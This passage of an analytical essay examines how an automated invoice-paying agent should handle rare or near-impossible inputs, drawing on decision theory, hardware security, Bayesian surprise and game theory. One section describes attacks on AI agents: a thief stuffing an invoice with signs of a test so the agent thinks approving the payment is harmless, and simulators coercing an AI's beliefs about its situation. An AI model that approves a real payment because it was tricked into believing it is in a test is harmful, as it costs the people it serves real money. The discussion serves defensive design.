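This rule doesn't use probabilities. It requires the invoice company to make the repair at once, since losing $200,000 is better than losing $10 million. It would still require the repair if the cost were $9 million and the string were likely to appear only once in the lifetime of the universe.

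Minimax gives poor results in ordinary cases. Under this rule, the walker in the earlier example would always carry an umbrella. When the chance of rain is 0.1%, carrying it is worth 5, while leaving it at home is worth 9.99 on average. The walker acts like someone who believes rain is at least as likely as not, whatever the actual chance.

For the invoice company, minimax may require giving up the agent. The company has found one fatal string and can't prove there are no others, so repairing this one may leave the worst case unchanged. Having people check every invoice at $5 each would cost $5 million a year, while the known flaw costs at most $10,000 a year in expected accidental losses.

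People who want protection from opponents need not accept this. Minimax assumes that the opponent controls everything, and a better model would include the opponent's limits. Suppose an opponent chooses a fraction q of the inputs and the rest follow the prior. A policy's value is then

(1 − q) × (average utility) + q × (worst-case utility)

Setting q to 0 gives ordinary expected utility, and setting it to 1 gives minimax. When the chance of rain is 0.1, leaving the umbrella is worth 9 on average and 0 at worst, so the walker should carry it only if an opponent controls the weather more than 44% of the time.

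Another approach is to let the opponent change any of the probabilities, but charge for it. Ortega and Lee (2018), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, study a formula that covers the whole range with one adjustable number, β:

value = (1/β) × log(sum over outcomes of P(outcome) × e^(β × U(outcome)))

The value approaches the ordinary average as β approaches zero, the worst outcome as β becomes very negative, and the best outcome as β becomes very positive. Ortega and Lee prove that an agent which maximises utility minus a penalty for departing from its initial policy acts as if it were playing against an imaginary opponent. The opponent can reduce the agent's utility, but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the reduction. The opponent's best strategy leaves the agent indifferent among its choices.

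When β is negative, the same mathematics describes an opponent who makes bad outcomes likelier and pays for every bit by which the new probabilities diverge from the prior. Making the fatal string certain takes 30 bits and does $10 million of damage, so the opponent's break-even price is about $330,000 a bit. At that price, the best attack gives the string a probability of about one half. At twice the price, the probability falls to about three in 100,000. A designer who uses this model has to estimate the price per bit for a real thief, which depends on the thief's resources.

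The model has a serious weakness, however, because it limits opponents by how improbable an input is rather than by how hard it is to find. Picking out one string of 20 characters takes 131 bits, whether the opponent must try up to 10^39 strings or only 1,900. A designer who assumed that each bit takes an opponent a lot of effort would conclude that the string was safe in both cases. The limits in the model must therefore be based on how opponents actually search. For learned systems, finding this out requires experiments, and later sections describe attacks on image classifiers and on much stronger systems.

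### Inputs that chip designers ignore

Chip designers have put the harmless view into practice for decades by deliberately allowing arbitrary behaviour for some inputs. *Why You Should Care About Don't Cares* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) defines a don't-care condition as an input for which a circuit's output does not matter. For example, the encryption method RSA requires an odd key, so a designer may leave the response to an even key unspecified. The software that turns the design into a circuit then chooses whatever response is most convenient, often the one that needs the fewest components.

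The gaps matter most in a chip's controller, which moves through a fixed set of states such as "loading data" and "result ready". Some of these states are protected because they give access to secrets or critical functions. *Security-Aware FSM Design Flow for Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities to Fault Attacks* (Nahiyan, Farahmandi and colleagues, 2018) explains that when design software fills the gaps, it can add states and transitions that the designer didn't specify. Some of these may bypass the normal checks and lead into a protected state.

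Engineers had already studied how to protect controllers against unlikely faults, mainly for use in space, where radiation can disturb a circuit. They usually assumed a single random fault. Nahiyan and colleagues argue that this assumption doesn't fit an intelligent attacker, who can choose a fault because of where it leads, so a spacecraft's controller can be extremely reliable against radiation and still be easy to attack.

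Whether a state "never occurs" also depends on how people treat the chip. Hu and colleagues describe states that a controller never reaches in normal operation, but that an attacker can force it into by physically disturbing the circuit. Some attackers don't need to disturb the circuit. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions*, by Dai and Yavuz, lists among possible attackers an ordinary user who knows that the gaps exist and tries random inputs in the hope of reaching a protected state.

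*CWE-1245*, an entry in the MITRE Corporation's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, covers controllers with undefined states. An attacker may be able to crash such a system or gain privileges on it. In the entry's example, a controller accepts eight possible inputs from a user, but its designer has specified responses to only six. One extra line fixes this by sending the controller to a known state after any other input. MITRE recommends defining every state and making the secure one the default, and rates this as highly effective. Like Chapman's block-stacking program, the extra line handles cases that nobody has considered individually.

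Filling every gap in the specification can take a lot of resources in a large design, but it may not be necessary. *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security* (Fern, 2016) examines a cryptographic chip design with 538 don't-care bits, each of which the design software could set to 0 or 1. Someone with access to the design could set these bits so that the chip revealed its secret key. Testing every possible input would not expose the change, because the chip would still meet its specification.

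Fern looked for the dangerous bits by comparing two copies of the design that differed in only one bit and checking whether any input could make their visible outputs differ. If none could, the bit was safe. The method found that 231 bits were safe and 35 were definitely dangerous. The other 272 were possibly dangerous, because the comparison relied on conditions the working chip might never reach.

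| Bits given a fixed value | Increase in the area of the control unit |
|---|---|
| Definitely dangerous | 0.04% |
| Definitely and possibly dangerous | 1.8% |
| All | 8% |

These results partly support both sides. More than two fifths of the arbitrary responses were harmless even against an attacker, and fixing all of them would have wasted space on the chip. But the dangerous ones took few resources to fix once someone had found them, and a designer who considered only the chip's intended function would have had no reason to look for them. The example is better evidence about unexamined behaviour than about rare inputs, because designers also leave behaviour unspecified under some common conditions. One example is the output of a memory buffer while nothing is reading from it.

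A further check showed that 39 of the 272 doubtful bits could have an effect only in parts of the design that the chip never reaches, and Fern reclassified them as safe. That is correct for a chip in normal operation, but an attacker who can force a controller into a state it never normally enters might still be able to use some of these bits.

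## The argument that a very improbable observation should change the agent's model

The ε × L bound and the search for fatal strings both concern responses chosen in advance. If an agent can still think when an observation arrives, the observation's earlier probability no longer reduces the stakes, because the observation has already happened. The observation is also evidence about the agent's model. If the model made it almost impossible, the model may be wrong about where the agent's inputs come from.

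### Choosing after the observation

An invoice agent without the flaw works out each decision afresh. When it receives the fatal string, it discards every possibility in which the string does not arrive and divides the probabilities of the rest by ε, so that they add up to 1. It divides by ε whichever action it is considering, so ε cannot affect which action is best. Before the string arrived, the difference between planning to pay and planning to ask a person was worth a hundredth of a cent. Now, if the agent sees a 1% chance that the invoice is fraudulent, paying has an expected loss of up to $100,000, while asking costs $5.

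A Bayesian agent, meaning one that revises its beliefs in this way, therefore has a definite response to any observation with positive probability. That response also matches the best plan the agent could have made beforehand, as long as nobody reacts to the plan itself. If a plan's response to E is worse than some alternative by an amount d, switching to the alternative raises the plan's expected utility by ε × d. This gain is tiny, but it means the original plan was not the best one, so only plans that fall slightly short of the best can respond senselessly to E.

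Almost every real policy falls slightly short. Designers train a system until its average score is good, and a shortfall of a hundredth of a cent does not show up in that average. If they then freeze the policy, the flawed agent pays when the string arrives, without reconsidering its response.

An agent that does reconsider has limited computing power, so its probabilities contain errors, and conditioning on a very improbable observation magnifies them. If its probabilities are accurate to within one in a trillion, it will plan very well in ordinary situations. But after an event with a probability of 10^-15, those errors can be a thousand times larger than the probabilities it has to compare. If the agent gave the observation a probability of zero, it can't condition on it at all, because that would require dividing by zero.

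### Improbable and surprising

Improbability alone is no reason to doubt a model, as Weinstein's warning about coin tosses implies. Every sequence of 40 flips of a fair coin has a probability of 1 in 2^40, or about 10^-12. An agent should suspect that the coin is unfair after seeing 40 heads in a row, but not after an equally improbable jumble of heads and tails.

The difference lies in the rival explanations. Bayes' rule for comparing a rival with the current model is

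odds after = odds before × P(observation, given the rival) / P(observation, given the current model)

Suppose one coin in a million has two heads. Such a coin is certain to produce 40 heads in 40 flips, so after 40 heads the odds that the coin is two-headed are 10^-6 × 2^40, or about 1.1 million to one. A mixed sequence of heads and tails would rule out a two-headed coin.

One could also invent a rival explanation for the jumble, such as a trick coin that always produces exactly that sequence. But each of the 2^40 sequences would need its own trick coin. If one coin in a million is a trick coin, only about one in 10^18 produces this sequence, and the odds in its favour after the jumble are still one in a million. Tailoring a rival to an observation afterwards gains nothing, provided the rival's prior reflects all the others that could have been tailored in the same way.

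Evidence for a two-headed coin builds up gradually. After ten heads, the odds that the coin is two-headed are still about one in a thousand, and after twenty they are about even. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's theory of coincidence, which Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016) describe in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, fits the early flips. It defines a coincidence as an event that an alternative explains better than the current view does, when the alternative still has too little support to be adopted.

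Two measures separate improbability from its effect on beliefs. The surprisal of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave it:

surprisal = −log P(observation)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit halves the probability. Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation moves the agent's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define it as the divergence between the beliefs after and before:

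Bayesian surprise = sum over models of P(model, given the observation) × log [P(model, given the observation) / P(model)]

If the observation leaves every belief as it was, each logarithm is zero and so is the sum. For an agent that believes one coin in a million has two heads and the rest are fair, the two measures rank the coin sequences in opposite orders:

| Result of 40 flips | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise |
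|---|---|---|
| One particular jumble | 40 bits | about 0.000001 bits |
| All heads | 20 bits | 20 bits |

The jumble has the higher surprisal because the agent's overall probability for 40 heads includes the one-in-a-million chance of a two-headed coin. An alarm based on surprisal would therefore react more strongly to the jumble than to the 40 heads. Itti and Baldi make the same point about data that are very improbable under both of two hypotheses. Such data are a strong outlier, but they carry very little surprise because they don't help the agent choose between the hypotheses.

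Television static is a more familiar case. Zarcone and colleagues explain that static is very surprising when it first appears because it suggests that the set has broken. After a few seconds the viewer expects more static, and Bayesian surprise falls to almost zero. Surprisal stays high because nobody can predict the next pattern of black and white dots.

Itti and Baldi tested whether people's attention follows Bayesian surprise by recording the eye movements of eight people watching video clips. About 72% of gaze shifts went to places more surprising than average, and the figure was 84% when all four people watching a clip looked at the same spot. Bayesian surprise predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next best measure, which detected outliers. Itti and Baldi calculated surprise from simple features such as colour and motion, so their results are evidence about what catches the eye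 but provide little evidence about when people doubt their view of the world.

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions and sorts them by whether they measure a failed prediction, the probability that the environment has changed, the agent's confidence, or the change in its beliefs. A failed prediction by itself is the least useful of these for an agent deciding whether to trust its model, because even a good model of a random process routinely fails to predict the details.

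### Inferring manipulation or a fault

Suppose the invoice agent receives a bill for exactly the amount in the company's bank account, to the cent. In ordinary trade, say, this would happen by coincidence once in 10^15 invoices. But a thief who had seen the balance might ask for all of it, and a software fault might copy the balance into the wrong field. Suppose that one invoice in a million involves manipulation or a fault, and that one in a thousand of those asks for the exact balance. The two explanations then compare as follows:

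manipulation or fault: 10^-6 × 10^-3 = 10^-9

ordinary trade: 1 × 10^-15 = 10^-15

The observation moves the odds that something is wrong from a million to one against to a million to one in favor. The agent did not need to know which kind of manipulation or fault to expect, because even a rival model that gives the observation only a one-in-a-thousand chance predicts it far better than the current model does.

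The result depends on the prior as well as the observation. If manipulation and faults affected only one invoice in 10^12, the odds would be even. If a thief or a fault were hardly more likely than an honest supplier to produce the exact balance, the observation would be almost no evidence of manipulation or a fault, however improbable it was.

The agent does not have to be nearly certain that something is wrong before it asks a person. If paying a bad invoice loses $10 million and asking costs $5, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a problem exceeds one in two million. The original chance of one in a million is already above that, so the agent should ask even without the update. For a $1,000 invoice the threshold is one in 200, and the agent should ask only because the odd amount has raised its estimate above that.

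This argument is a reply to people who consider the response to a rare input unimportant, but it applies only to agents that update their models after such an input. A neural network that learned to map invoices to payments may have no mechanism for comparing explanations. Under the third position, the designer must then build an agent that compares them or attach a monitor that does so.

### When the agent had ruled the observation out

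Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the invoice agent assigns zero probability to manipulation and faults, it will treat the bill for the exact balance as a coincidence, even if the chance of that coincidence is 10^-15. Further evidence can make the error worse. If ten suppliers each bill for the exact balance, the agent will grow confident in whatever innocent explanation it still allows, such as a strange new billing custom.

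The usual precaution is Cromwell's rule, under which an agent should never assign a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic alone doesn't settle. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 urged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The rule is close to regularity, the principle that Easwaran and Hajek reject, and has the same problem with a dart that can land on infinitely many points. But an agent with a finite list of hypotheses can easily follow the rule.

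Following the rule may not help much, because it sets no minimum probability. An agent that gave manipulation a probability of 10^-30 would obey the rule and still conclude, at odds of 10^18 to one, that the bill for the exact balance was a coincidence. A more useful rule would be to give each serious possibility a high enough probability that realistic evidence could make it likely.

An agent may also assign probability zero to one of its own possible acts. Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, considers an agent that compares two acts by the utility it would expect given that it performed each one. A perfectly rational agent is certain to choose the better act, so it gives the worse one probability zero, which leaves the expected utility of the worse act undefined and the comparison impossible. Pruss at first thought that human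 fallibility solves this, since real people always have some chance of choosing badly, but he doubts that anyone has a positive chance of choosing a year of torture over a doughnut.

Other theories keep the zeros and add instructions for what to believe if one of the excluded events happens. A conditional probability system, an idea associated with the economist Roger Myerson, starts with a separate set of beliefs for every event the agent could learn about, including those it considers impossible. After learning E, the agent must be certain of E, and its beliefs must fit together by the rule

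P(G, given E) = P(G, given F) × P(F, given E)

whenever G is a part of F and F is a part of E. Where the probabilities are positive, this is just the textbook rule for learning. Where they are zero, it stops the agent from choosing its new beliefs separately for each surprise.

Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, prove that this is equivalent to a simpler model in which the agent has an ordered list of beliefs. When the agent learns something, it applies Bayes' rule to the first belief on the list that gives the new information a positive probability.

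Their example is a coin with two edges, one thick and one worn thin. The agent's first belief is that the coin lands heads or tails, with equal probability. Its second is that the coin lands on an edge, with probability 7/8 for the thick edge and 1/8 for the thin one. Its third is that the coin lands on one of two precisely marked spots. If the agent learns that the coin showed neither face and missed the thick edge, it moves from the first belief to the second and becomes certain of the thin edge. It never considers the marked spots, because the second belief still allows for what it learned.

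The list resembles the ranked priors of Blume and colleagues, but their lower priors break ties when the agent plans. In ordered surprises, the lower priors have no effect until a surprise occurs. The agent will have a sensible response if the excluded event happens and it has time to think, but it has no reason to prepare one beforehand. So the theory does not remove the indifference to null events when somebody must fix the policy in advance.

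### Changing the model at a threshold

Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, extends this kind of switch to events that are merely improbable. He wants to describe how people behave, and they often react more strongly to unexpected news than Bayes' rule prescribes. One of his examples is an investor whose economic model makes a financial crisis possible but very unlikely. When the crisis comes, the investor updates the model and also wonders whether it was the wrong one to use.

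In the Hypothesis Testing model, the agent has several theories, each of which assigns probabilities to events, and gives each theory a weight. It begins by adopting the theory with the largest weight and ignoring the others. When news arrives, the agent checks how probable the news was under this theory. If that probability is above a set threshold, the agent keeps the theory and applies Bayes' rule within it.

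If the probability is at or below the threshold, the agent returns to its full set of theories. It multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that the theory gave the news, adopts the theory with the largest product, and applies Bayes' rule within that one. For an invoice agent with a threshold of one in a million, the choice might look like this:

| Theory | Original weight | Probability of the news | Product |
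|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trade | 0.9 | 10^-9 | 9 × 10^-10 |
| New supplier software | 0.09 | 10^-6 | 9 × 10^-8 |
| Fraud | 0.01 | 10^-3 | 10^-5 |

The agent starts with the theory of ordinary trade, finds that this theory gave the news a probability below the threshold, and switches to fraud. An orthodox Bayesian with the same weights would average over all three theories and end up about 99% sure of fraud, so the two agents end with similar beliefs. They differ more before the news, when the Bayesian plans for a 1% chance of fraud and Ortoleva's agent acts as if there were none. They would also differ if two theories had nearly equal products of weight and likelihood, since Ortoleva's agent would adopt only the theory with the larger product.

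Ortoleva suggests that someone might use one theory at a time because estimating a theory takes effort, because people may dislike being reminded how little they know, and because simple theories are less likely to fit accidental patterns in past data. The first reason is the most relevant to a machine with limited computing power.

The model restricts how beliefs may change. Suppose that an agent who learns A would be sure of B, one who learns B would be sure of C, and one who learns C would be sure of A. Ortoleva's main axiom requires the agent to have the same preferences after all three pieces of news, which prevents its beliefs from going in a circle. He also requires that one theory always has the largest product. Otherwise, an agent could give every conceivable theory the same weight and justify any reaction. When the threshold is zero, the agent follows Bayes' rule wherever the rule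 applies and switches theories only after events it had considered impossible.

Weinstein objected that some event with a probability below the threshold may be certain to occur, as in a long run of coin flips. This objection is weaker against the second half of the procedure, in which the agent compares its theories. A jumbled sequence of 40 flips falls below a threshold of one in a million and triggers the comparison, but the agent can still conclude that the coin is fair, having only wasted some effort. The threshold is therefore a reasonable rule for when to check a theory, even though it is a poor test of whether the theory is wrong.

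Comparing products also gives different answers from using an ordered list. In the coin example, Dominiak and colleagues give the three beliefs weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The news is again that the coin showed neither face and missed the thick edge. Under the belief in edges, this had a probability of 1/8, so the product is 1/24. Under the belief in marked spots, it had a probability of 1, so the product is 1/6. Ortoleva's agent therefore concludes that the coin hit a marked spot, whereas the agent with the ordered list was certain of the thin edge. Ortoleva's rule is closer to ordinary Bayesian reasoning because the agent can adopt a less plausible theory if it predicted the news better.

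### How people react to outcomes they had not foreseen

These agents all have the surprising event on their list of possibilities, but a person may never have thought of it. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, describes a planner who chooses a site for a nuclear power plant on an island without considering a tsunami. When such a person becomes aware of a new possibility, Dietrich's theory requires the probabilities of the old ones to change by the same factor.

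The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø call a similar rule reverse Bayesianism. Suppose someone thinks a late payment is nine times as likely to come from a clerical error as from a bank failure, and then learns that fraud is also possible. If fraud receives a probability of 20%, the probabilities of clerical error and bank failure fall from 90% and 10% to 72% and 8%, which keeps their ratio at nine to one. The rule does not determine how much probability fraud should receive.

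In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) tested the rule on 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. Each group watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, and then estimated the share of each prize. The experimenters brought out a hidden second urn, showed that it contained a new prize, and emptied its 15 balls into the first. The new prize was worth 15 tokens in some groups and 375 in others. The participants then estimated all the shares again and earned money for accuracy.

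The participants' estimates for the two old prizes fell by about 8 to 14 percentage points, and the ratio between them stayed almost the same on average. Three of the four groups showed no significant change in the ratio, and the fourth showed a significant but very small one. Only about a fifth of the participants kept the ratio exactly constant, while the others moved it slightly up or down.

Slides that Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) presented at an economics conference show that, before the second urn appeared, 327 of the 344 participants gave estimates that added up to exactly 100%. This was correct for about half of the participants, because the experimenters had told them that the urn held only two prizes. The other 193 knew that new prizes might appear at any point, but only six of them left any of the 100% for a prize they had not seen.

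People are more open to unseen possibilities when asked about them directly. In a second experiment, 174 students drew marbles from virtual urns and after each draw gave a probability for any colour that had not yet appeared. About a third still expected a new colour after 30 draws. When a new colour did appear, the ratios between the probabilities of the familiar colours again stayed roughly constant.

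Becker (2023) acknowledges in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes* that these results do not distinguish participants who follow reverse Bayesianism from those who never think about the old ratio again, since both leave it unchanged. Becker therefore registered a follow-up with 241 participants, in which the contents of the urns could change completely partway through a series of 40 draws. Everyone knew this might happen, and half also knew the new mixture would contain five equally common colours.

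In *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) report that people treat the two situations differently. They keep the old ratios when the new world contains parts of the old one, but when a complete change of regime is possible, they eventually replace their old model with a very different one. This is sensible, and roughly what an agent should do under the third position. But an agent that has to respond to a single strange invoice may not replace its model in time.

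### Explanations missing from the model

An agent can shift its belief only to explanations it already considers. If the invoice agent considers only ordinary trade and fraud, and the truth is something else, a strange observation may make it confidently wrong. Suppose that one invoice in 100,000 is part of an arrangement to close a bank account, and one in a hundred of those asks for the exact balance. The probability of such a request is then 10^-7, a hundred times the 10^-9 for manipulation or a fault. An agent that didn't know about these arrangements would be almost certain that something was wrong, even though the odds were a hundred to one in favor of an account closure.

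Adding a hypothesis called "something else" does not solve the problem unless the agent knows how probable the observation is under it. The agent can give the hypothesis a prior, but "something else" makes no specific predictions from which to calculate that probability. If the agent makes up a high probability after seeing the observation, "something else" will always beat the other hypotheses, just as a trick coin tailored to the observed sequence would if the agent ignored the trick coins tailored to other sequences.

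One way around this is to specify in advance, in broad terms, what a changed world would look like. In the framework that Modirshanechi and colleagues use, the environment has a small chance of changing abruptly in each period. If it does, the agent returns to the broad beliefs it held before it had any data. Suppose that chance is one in a thousand, and the agent sees an invoice whose probability is 10^-9 given everything it has learned but 10^-4 under its original beliefs. The odds that the environment has changed are then about 10^-3 × 10^-4 / 10^-9, or 100 to one.

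The agent has concluded that its experience no longer applies, without identifying why. The calculation still depends on the broad beliefs being broad enough. It also doesn't determine which action is best in the new environment, so the agent will usually need a fallback, such as asking a person.

### Evidence that looks staged

Once an agent considers that somebody may have manufactured its inputs, attackers can manipulate that belief. The simplest attack on a suspicious agent that handles invoices is to send it bizarre invoices in the name of an honest supplier. If the agent responds by freezing the supplier's payments, a competitor can put the supplier in difficulty by sending a few emails. A thief could instead fill an invoice with signs that the agent is in a test, so that it believes the payment isn't real and approving it does no harm.

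Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an extreme version. A very powerful system somewhere else could run many simulations of an AI, so that the AI could not tell whether it was the original or a copy. The most likely explanation of its inputs would then be that it was in a simulation, and the simulator could choose what was true there. If the AI's goals referred to the causes of its inputs, such as the programmers behind the keystrokes, the simulator could change the AI's behavior. The distant system might not need to run the simulations, as long as the AI expected it to run them.

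The essay *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* tells a similar story about an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. People ask it whether fighting an alien civilisation or accepting its demands would leave their president happier in ten years. War would be the better choice on any normal calculation. But the oracle reasons that simulations of such a moment take few resources to run and probably outnumber the real one, and that the simulators probably favour the aliens. The simulators would reward advice to give in by showing an approving president, so the oracle predicts that giving in will lead to approval.

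The essay's main reply is that people asked the oracle for the wrong quantity. They wanted a good decision, and a decision matters far more if the situation is real than if it is a short simulation. An agent that weighs each possibility by how much its decision would matter will mostly act as if its situation is real, even when it thinks it is probably in a simulation.

The same calculation protects the invoice agent from a thief who convinces it that it is 99.9% likely to be in a test. Paying costs nothing in a test, but there is still one chance in a thousand of losing $10 million, an expected loss of $10,000. Asking a person costs $5 either way, so the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.99995% sure that the payment is not real. This works because an unnecessary question costs so little. The calculation helps less when both actions could cause large losses if the agent has misjudged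 its situation.

Christiano, in comments on the Arbital entry, treats the problem mostly as a failure of learning. An agent that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation may make tens of thousands of errors before it changes its mind, but he hopes it would correct itself after the hundredth failed prediction. Even a few errors could be serious, he adds, because many systems might make them at the same moment. Another commenter replies that the belief might be true, because somebody might really be running millions of copies, in which case a method that removes only false beliefs would not help. This disagreement is about an exotic case, whereas the invoice examples involve ordinary email fraud. Christiano thinks researchers should concentrate on more ordinary failures for now.

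### Dismissing true reports

An agent that doubts near-impossible observations will sometimes doubt a true one. Becker and colleagues recall that in 2005 the investment bank Lehman Brothers' worst case for the American housing market was a 5% fall in prices over three years, followed by a recovery. A program that used the same assumptions would have rated the later figures as almost impossible. If it also allowed for occasional failures in its data feed, it could have concluded that the feed was broken and ignored the crash.

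The program would have reasoned the same way as in the update for the bill. Suppose an event has a probability of 10^-9, a forged report of it has a probability of 10^-6, and a genuine report is certain if the event happens. After one report, the odds are a thousand to one that it is a forgery. If its figures are accurate, an agent that rejects all such reports will be right about 999 times in 1,000, but the genuine report it rejects may be the one that matters most.

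More evidence of the same kind does not always correct the mistake. The physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed a telepathy test from the 1940s in which the parapsychologist Samuel Soal had a Mrs Stewart guess which of five cards another person had picked. She was right 9,410 times in 37,100 attempts, according to *miracles and why not to believe them*, an essay on the case. Chance alone would have given about 7,420 correct guesses, and the excess is nearly 26 times the typical random variation, which is far too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

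Jaynes still did not believe that Mrs Stewart was telepathic, because he found several other explanations, including deception, more plausible. Suppose a reader gives deception a prior probability of one in a thousand and telepathy one in a billion, and thinks the results are equally likely under either. The results will almost rule out chance, but deception will remain a million times as likely as telepathy, whether the experiment uses 37,100 cards or 37 million. Even if Mrs Stewart had been telepathic, Soal could not have convinced this reader by repeating the experiment. He would have needed a different experiment, in which deception was much less likely to succeed.

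For the same reason, an agent that suspects a forged report should look for evidence that would be hard to forge. If a second source would repeat a forgery only one time in a thousand, its agreement brings the odds in the example to about even, and agreement from a third source of the same quality makes the event a thousand times likelier than a forgery. Ten more reports through a channel that the forger controls would not change the odds. An agent that doubts an invoice should therefore call the supplier on the number it already has on file, not the one printed on the invoice.

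## Events whose probability depends on the planned response

If thieves know that the invoice agent telephones the supplier about every odd invoice, few of them will forge one. Odd invoices are then rare because the agent checks them. If a designer notices that the calls hardly ever catch anybody and removes them to save time, the forgeries will return. The ε × L bound assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on the response chosen for it, which is false when other people act on the response they expect.

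### A market that nobody enters

Suppose one firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself, and a rival is deciding whether to enter. If the rival enters, the incumbent can either share the market or start a price war.

| What happens | Incumbent's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 2 | 0 |
| The rival enters and the incumbent accommodates | 1 | 1 |
| The rival enters and the incumbent fights | −1 | −1 |

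If the rival knows that the incumbent will fight, it stays out, and the incumbent collects 2 without ever having to fight. Now suppose the incumbent would accommodate with probability a. The rival's expected payoff from entering is

a × 1 + (1 − a) × (−1) = 2a − 1

When a is 0.6, the rival's expected payoff from entering is 0.2, which is better than the 0 from staying out, so the rival enters. The same formula gives the incumbent's expected payoff after entry, so entry lowers the incumbent's payoff from 2 to 0.2.

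The two plans differ only in what the incumbent would do if the rival entered, which had never happened. While the incumbent planned to fight, the probability of entry was zero, so the bound would allow no difference between the plans. The actual difference is 1.8, because the rival enters under the other plan.

A small change in a can also cause a large loss. At a = 0.49 the rival stays out and the incumbent gets 2, while at a = 0.51 the rival enters and the incumbent gets 0.02. Suppose the incumbent trains pricing software on its own records. No rival entered during those years, because the incumbent had a reputation for fighting, so the training doesn't shape how the software responds to entry. The software could match the old managers' decisions in every past year and still prompt a rival to enter as soon as the rival worked out how it would respond.

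All this requires a rival who knows or can guess the plan. If rivals entered only by mistake, with a probability of one in a billion regardless of the plan, the choice between fighting and accommodating would change the incumbent's expected payoff by two billionths, and the view that arbitrary behavior is harmless would be right.

### Why Nash equilibrium allows senseless plans

A rival who cannot read the incumbent's plan can try to predict it from the incumbent's interests. The standard tool for this is Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In one equilibrium of the entry game, the rival enters and the incumbent accommodates. In others, the rival stays out because the incumbent plans to fight at least half the time.

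The rival can stay out in equilibrium even though a price war would hurt the incumbent. As long as the rival stays out, the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans to do after entry, so it cannot gain by changing its plan. Entry is a null event for the incumbent, so its planned response does not affect its expected utility. Nash equilibrium therefore permits a response that would harm the player who makes it, as long as the response gives nobody a reason to trigger it. Rasmusen (2005) explains in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* that a threat still "has an influence even if it is never used".

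In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, now called subgame perfection. A subgame is the rest of a game from a point at which every player knows everything that has happened. Plans are subgame perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that nobody reaches. After entry, the incumbent gets 1 by accommodating and −1 by fighting, so it must plan to accommodate. The rival foresees this and enters.

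Selten was not satisfied with this standard. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he explained that it left some difficulties at unreached points, and introduced a stronger one. Weibull (2015), in *Lecture 4*, describes the idea behind it: players have "trembling hands" and know it, so they occasionally make a move they did not intend. Selten treats perfect rationality as the limit of this behaviour as the mistakes become ever rarer. If the rival enters by mistake with probability δ, the incumbent's two plans are worth

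fight: 2 × (1 − δ) − 1 × δ = 2 − 3δ

accommodate: 2 × (1 − δ) + 1 × δ = 2 − δ

Accommodating is better for every positive δ, however small, so the plan to fight fails the test.

Trembles also make it risky to depend on someone else's perfect behaviour. Rasmusen describes a game in which Smith can end play or hand the next move to Jones. Smith's payoff is the same whether Smith ends the game or Jones moves correctly, but it is lower if Jones slips. Handing over the move is therefore consistent with subgame perfection but not with trembling-hand perfection.

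### When a senseless response is worth having

The threat to fight is not credible under either of Selten's standards, because the incumbent would not want to carry it out. But the incumbent gets 2 if everybody believes it would fight, and only 1 if it responds sensibly to entry. Rasmusen notes that the incumbent would fight only if it could bind itself in advance, and that it would then never need to fight. He recommends modelling the commitment as an earlier move in the game. If the incumbent can make that move, it should commit to fighting.

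The commitment is worth having even if rivals sometimes enter by mistake, with probability δ. An incumbent committed to always fighting expects 2 − 3δ, which is more than the 1 it expects without the commitment as long as δ is below one third. It does better still by committing to fight slightly more than half the time, because rivals who know this still stay out unless they make a mistake, and the incumbent expects about 2 − 2δ.

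People can also make a threat credible by paying for it beforehand. Suppose a plaintiff has a weak case with an expected award of $1,000. Filing the suit costs $500, and a trial would cost the plaintiff $5,000 and the defendant $10,000. The defendant can refuse to settle because the plaintiff would not spend $5,000 to win $1,000, so the plaintiff does not sue. But in a variant that Rasmusen analyses, the plaintiff pays the lawyer a nonrefundable $5,000 in advance. Going to trial then costs the plaintiff nothing more, so the threat is credible. The defendant would lose $11,000 on average at trial and will accept any settlement below that. If they settle for just under $11,000, the plaintiff avoids a trial and makes almost $5,500 after subtracting the filing and lawyer's fees.

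A designer who publishes a program that always fights, and cannot later change it, has made a similar commitment. Fighting looks senseless once a rival has entered, but it is not arbitrary, because the designer chose it for its effect on rivals. An unplanned response might deter rivals or attract them, and the designer would not know which.

### Beliefs after an unexpected move

Subgame perfection places few restrictions on a player who knows that something unexpected has happened but not exactly what. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2023) gives an example in which the first player can stop the game, go left or go right. If the game continues, the second player must guess the direction and gets 1 for guessing correctly and 0 otherwise. The first player gets 2 if the second guesses left and 0 if the second guesses right, whatever the true direction. Suppose stopping gives the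 first player 1.

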